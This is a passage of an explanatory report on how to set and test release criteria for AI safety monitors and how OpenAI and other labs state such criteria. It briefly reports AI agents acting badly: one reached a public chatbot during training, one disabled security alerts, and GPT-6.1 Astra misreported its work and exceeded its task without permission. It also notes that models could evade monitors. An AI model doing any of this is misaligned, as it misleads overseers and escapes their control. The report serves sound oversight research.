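**Several held-out sets.** Testing short, long and multi-turn conversations separately, with a criterion for each, extends the claim to every kind of data tested. It also prevents a good result on one kind from hiding a bad one on another. If the criterion allowed a measured miss rate of at most 10% on each set, the selected Gemini probe would pass on three of the five attack sets and fail on multi-turn and rewritten attacks. False alarms also need a criterion for each set. Another probe in the same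 study missed less than 9% of the attacks in every set but flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts.

Requiring a monitor to pass on every set doesn't raise the chance of a false pass, for the same reason that IDx-DR's two endpoints needed no correction, but it does make a good monitor more likely to fail. With four sets of 59 attacks and no misses allowed, a monitor that misses 1% of each kind has only a 9% chance of passing all four. Allowing two misses in 124 attacks per set raises this to 58%, but the developer then needs 496 attacks in total instead of 236. Passing every set still doesn't show how the monitor performs on kinds of data that nobody thought to include.

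**A margin in the threshold.** A developer who expects harmless scores to rise by at most 1 can set the threshold at 4.09 to keep false alarms within 0.1%. The confirmatory test can then support a claim about false alarms that holds after a shift of that size. However, the developer needs some basis for estimating the shift, and if it never happens, the margin raises the miss rate from 18% to 54%. Lowering the threshold to protect against misses would instead increase false alarms. The safety margin for 95% assurance doesn't protect against a shift, because it covers only chance variation in the calibration sample.

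**Recalibration by a fixed rule.** The developer can freeze a rule for setting the threshold instead of the threshold itself. For example, the developer might take 10,000 recent harmless conversations each month and set the threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate with 95% assurance. The claim then covers both the monitor and the rule, so the test has to include both. For each new setting, the developer would recalibrate on some of the cases and measure the error rates on others. New thresholds from the rule wouldn't need another confirmatory test, but a threshold adjusted by hand would.

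Recalibration works well if all scores move together. If only the harmless scores rise, it restores the false alarm rate but triples the miss rate. A hospital can avoid this by recalibrating on past sepsis cases, but a monitor's developer seldom has enough recent harmful examples.

Using unlabelled traffic takes less work than labelling it, but it adds another risk. Suppose the rule keeps total alarms at 0.1% of traffic, and harmful conversations rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The extra alarms push the threshold up to about 3.44, and the miss rate rises from 18% to 29% just as the monitor becomes more important. Attackers could also raise the threshold by sending many harmless requests that score highly. The rule should therefore include an upper limit on the threshold, and reaching that limit should require a new test.

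Checking the alarm rate after release adds nothing to the claim, but it can show that the traffic no longer resembles the held-out data. The alarm rate is very sensitive to changes in the scores of harmless traffic. In the example, a rise of only 0.1 in these scores increases false alarms from 1,000 to about 1,400 a day, whereas the daily count normally varies by only about 32 if alarms are independent. The developer should decide in advance what range is acceptable and what to do outside it, such as pausing automatic blocking while people review the alarms. As in the hospitals, more alarms may also mean more real cases, so someone has to label a sample before the developer concludes that the monitor has become worse.

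The same check is almost useless for detecting misses. If harmful scores fall by 1, the monitor catches about 5 harmful conversations a day instead of 8, and total alarms drop from 1,008 to 1,005. To notice this, the developer has to run known attacks through the live monitor and record their scores. Repeating the same attacks every day would reveal a technical fault, such as a probe reading the wrong position, but the developer needs new attacks to detect a change in how people attack the system.

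## Release criteria published by AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish frameworks that describe when a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A framework could also state how well a monitor must perform before the developer relies on it. OpenAI's recent documents describe dangerous capabilities in detail, but their usual standard for safeguards is that the remaining risk must be acceptable. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, press reports gave the company's reasons but no score the model had needed to reach.

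### Capability thresholds and safeguard criteria

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations.

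On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework sorts capabilities into three tiers. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier, then makes a "holistic judgment" from the model's scores and other evidence, such as attacks by human experts. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

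The section on safeguards in OpenAI's framework has no comparable scores. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further mitigations. The framework defines severe harm to include an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but its sections on risk and safeguards set no maximum probability for such an incident and no maximum miss rate for the monitors that should help prevent it.

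This gap matters most where a monitor is the main safeguard. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may be a better defence against manipulation, such as political influence operations, than testing the model beforehand. For loss of control, the capability tiers depend on monitoring. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A monitor that performed well on an earlier model could therefore fail on a second-tier model, so the developer would have to test the monitor again on the new model's behaviour.

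The other two companies used similar language in 2025, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic planned to argue that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels". Google DeepMind planned for its governance bodies to approve a response once a model reached an "alert threshold". That term refers to tests of a model's capabilities, not to a monitor's alarm threshold.

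The papers on Anthropic's two-stage defence and Google DeepMind's Gemini probes explain how the researchers set alarm thresholds but do not commit either company to withholding a monitor that misses too much.

### OpenAI's plans for safety cases and monitoring

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes models harder to assess.

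OpenAI's guidelines cover training but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend live monitoring with high recall and alerts that can pause a run automatically. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds for blocking a run. The article gives no figures for any of these. Several senior managers would review the safety case and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The run would also pause if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time.

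"High recall" is a weak requirement without a limit on false alarms, which are especially disruptive when alerts automatically pause the run. If a run includes 100,000 agent sessions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff have to acknowledge about 100 false alerts a day to keep the run going, and they may start doing so without reading them.

Live monitoring also needs a time limit, because a test that counts only misses would score a detection as a success however long the response took. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. The monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

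In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. If only successful attempts count, stronger safeguards will lower the number of incidents even when the model attempts misbehaviour just as often. A monitor's test would then have fewer harmful cases, because it would leave out blocked attempts that the monitor should also have caught.

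OpenAI has since given monitors a larger part in its release process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The company also evaluates each model's monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later proposed that companies agree on capability limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the criteria for the first limit would focus on monitorability because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.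 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare across laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release after internal tests. The model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

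Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas. It had improved in persistence and was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved in the 20 September incident.

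None of these reports gives the threshold. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal did not identify the two evaluations. The public therefore knows what kind of behaviour failed, but not how often it occurred, what rate OpenAI would have accepted, or whether OpenAI had fixed that rate before the test.

The comparison with GPT-6 Astra suggests that OpenAI may have required the new model to be no worse than the old one. Such a rule needs a margin to allow for chance differences in scores. A new model exactly as good as its predecessor has a 99.9% chance of scoring lower on at least one of ten independent evaluations. But if the margin is measured from the previous model at each release, performance can decline gradually, as in the simulations of medical algorithms. If OpenAI instead used a fixed standard, outsiders cannot tell how close GPT-6 Astra had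 come to failing it.

OpenAI hopes to train further versions from the same base model. Its later post *How we measure alignment* describes how the company runs fixed sets of test cases on successive models to track known problems. The system cards for GPT-6.2, in which OpenAI reports on those models' tests, cover both misleading users and exceeding permissions. Fixed tests make it easy to notice when a new model is worse, but each round of results can influence how OpenAI trains the next model.

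The table compares two of these documents with the reports on GPT-6.1 Astra, using the same questions for each. The questions about an alarm threshold do not apply to Astra because OpenAI was testing a model rather than a monitor.

| Question | OpenAI's governance framework, sections on risk and safeguards | OpenAI's post on measuring alignment | Press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
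| Alarm threshold or false alarm rate | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not applicable |
| Data used to set it | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not applicable |
| Numerical release criterion, stated beforehand | Not disclosed; the remaining risk must be acceptable | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Unseen test data | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; fixed tests are in use across models | Not disclosed |
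| Who runs the test | OpenAI, with some outside evaluations | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Consequence of failure | No deployment without further mitigations | Results inform decisions about training and deployment | OpenAI cancelled the release |

OpenAI discloses the most about what happens after a failure. The Astra decision shows that a bad result can stop a release. By contrast, the disclosures from the IDx-DR trial let readers recalculate the result and disagree about how strong it was.

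### What outside assessments found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

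Stelling and colleagues' criteria distinguish key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous a model is, from key control indicators, which measure how well a safeguard works. Under these criteria, a framework should pair the two, so that a given level of risk requires a given level of control. For example, a company might promise that once a model can help novices make a known pathogen, its monitor must miss fewer than 1% of requests for such help. If the company couldn't achieve this, it would have to pause development or deployment. Stelling and colleagues also expect the company to argue, using a model of the risk, that 1% is low enough.

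All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the assessment that covers tolerances and indicators, had the lowest combined best-practice score, at 39%, compared with 75% for governance. Companies can copy governance arrangements from other industries, but there is no established method for calculating the miss rate that a given AI risk requires.

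The scores measure written commitments, and a company may test its monitors more or less carefully than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both this limitation and the subjective judgement involved in the scoring. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly justifying the change.

The law may discourage developers from publishing precise criteria. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to keep the miss rate below 1% is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate" monitoring, because it gives a regulator something definite to check.

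*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts rated statements about thresholds in autumn 2024. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should publicly disclose when a system exceeds one. They also saw conflicts of interest as a problem, because a company may underestimate a risk, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

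The experts disagreed about how to justify particular thresholds and how many there should be. The survey included a question on whether thresholds should be quantitative, but Schuett and colleagues do not include this in their summary of the qualities that participants generally agreed on. The questions covered thresholds for AI systems in general, including limits on the computing power used in training, so the answers are only indirect evidence about criteria for monitors. The survey had no direct question on whether thresholds were appropriate, and some participants questioned this.

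### The dispute over numerical criteria

The main argument for a numerical limit is that it prevents people from changing their minds about what counts as good enough. Suppose a monitor misses 7 of 100 harmful cases just before a planned launch. If the standard is "sufficient" detection, managers can point out that the misses were mild, that other safeguards exist, or that a competitor's monitor is worse. Each point may be true, but nobody would have looked for it if the monitor had missed 2. With a written limit of 5% missed, the monitor fails, and anyone who wants to release it has to argue openly for an exception. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance lets people see when a company later weakens its standards.

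Critics reply that people optimise for whatever number decides the outcome. This is known as Goodhart's law, and Schuett and colleagues listed it among the possible challenges in their survey. A developer whose monitor misses 10 of 100 harmful cases can add 100 easy ones, catch them all and report a miss rate of 5% instead of 10% without improving the monitor. Freezing the test cases along with the number prevents this, and someone outside the company can choose the cases. It is harder to prevent a developer from concentrating on the kinds of harm in the test and neglecting others.

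The number may also be wrong because the developer set it before understanding the risk. In the earlier example, a service receives 10 harmful conversations a day, or 3,650 a year. A 5% miss rate lets through about 180 of them. If the service turns out to receive 100 a day, the same monitor meets the same criterion and lets through about 1,800. A developer could instead start from the number of undetected cases it is willing to accept:

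maximum miss rate = tolerated misses per year / expected harmful cases per year.

If a developer tolerates 10 missed harmful cases a year and expects 3,650 harmful cases, its monitor can miss at most 0.27% of them. Showing this with 95% confidence requires testing the monitor on about 1,100 independent harmful cases without a miss. If the developer expects 36,500 harmful cases a year, the test requires about 10,900. This calculation makes the criterion easier to justify, but it depends on a forecast of the number of harmful requests and can require more test cases than the developer can collect.

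OpenAI gives further reasons for not relying on a fixed score. It found that some models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although models that did better on the test also tended to do better in use. Such a test can help in choosing between two models even if it gives the wrong absolute rate. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for failures that its fixed tests do not cover, and observes how models behave when used inside the company. One agent there disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages, and even a monitor with a very low miss rate is no help if its alerts are not delivered.

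These are good reasons to consider more than one number, but a developer can still treat the numerical criterion as a minimum, so that managers may withhold a monitor that passed but may not release one that failed. An inadequate monitor with a 5% chance of passing the test would then have at most a 5% chance of release. If managers also released a fifth of the monitors that failed, that maximum would rise to 24%. The strict rule will sometimes block a monitor that would have reduced harm, especially if the alternative is to run the service with no monitor. The developer should therefore decide beforehand whether failure means withholding only the monitor or also the model that depends on it.

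Criteria also have to change as developers learn more. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of the document dated from 2023, so there were good reasons to revise it. But a company is under the most pressure to relax a threshold when its next model is about to cross it. If OpenAI publishes both versions with the reason for each change, and applies the new criteria only to models it has not yet tested, outsiders can judge whether it has improved or lowered its standards.
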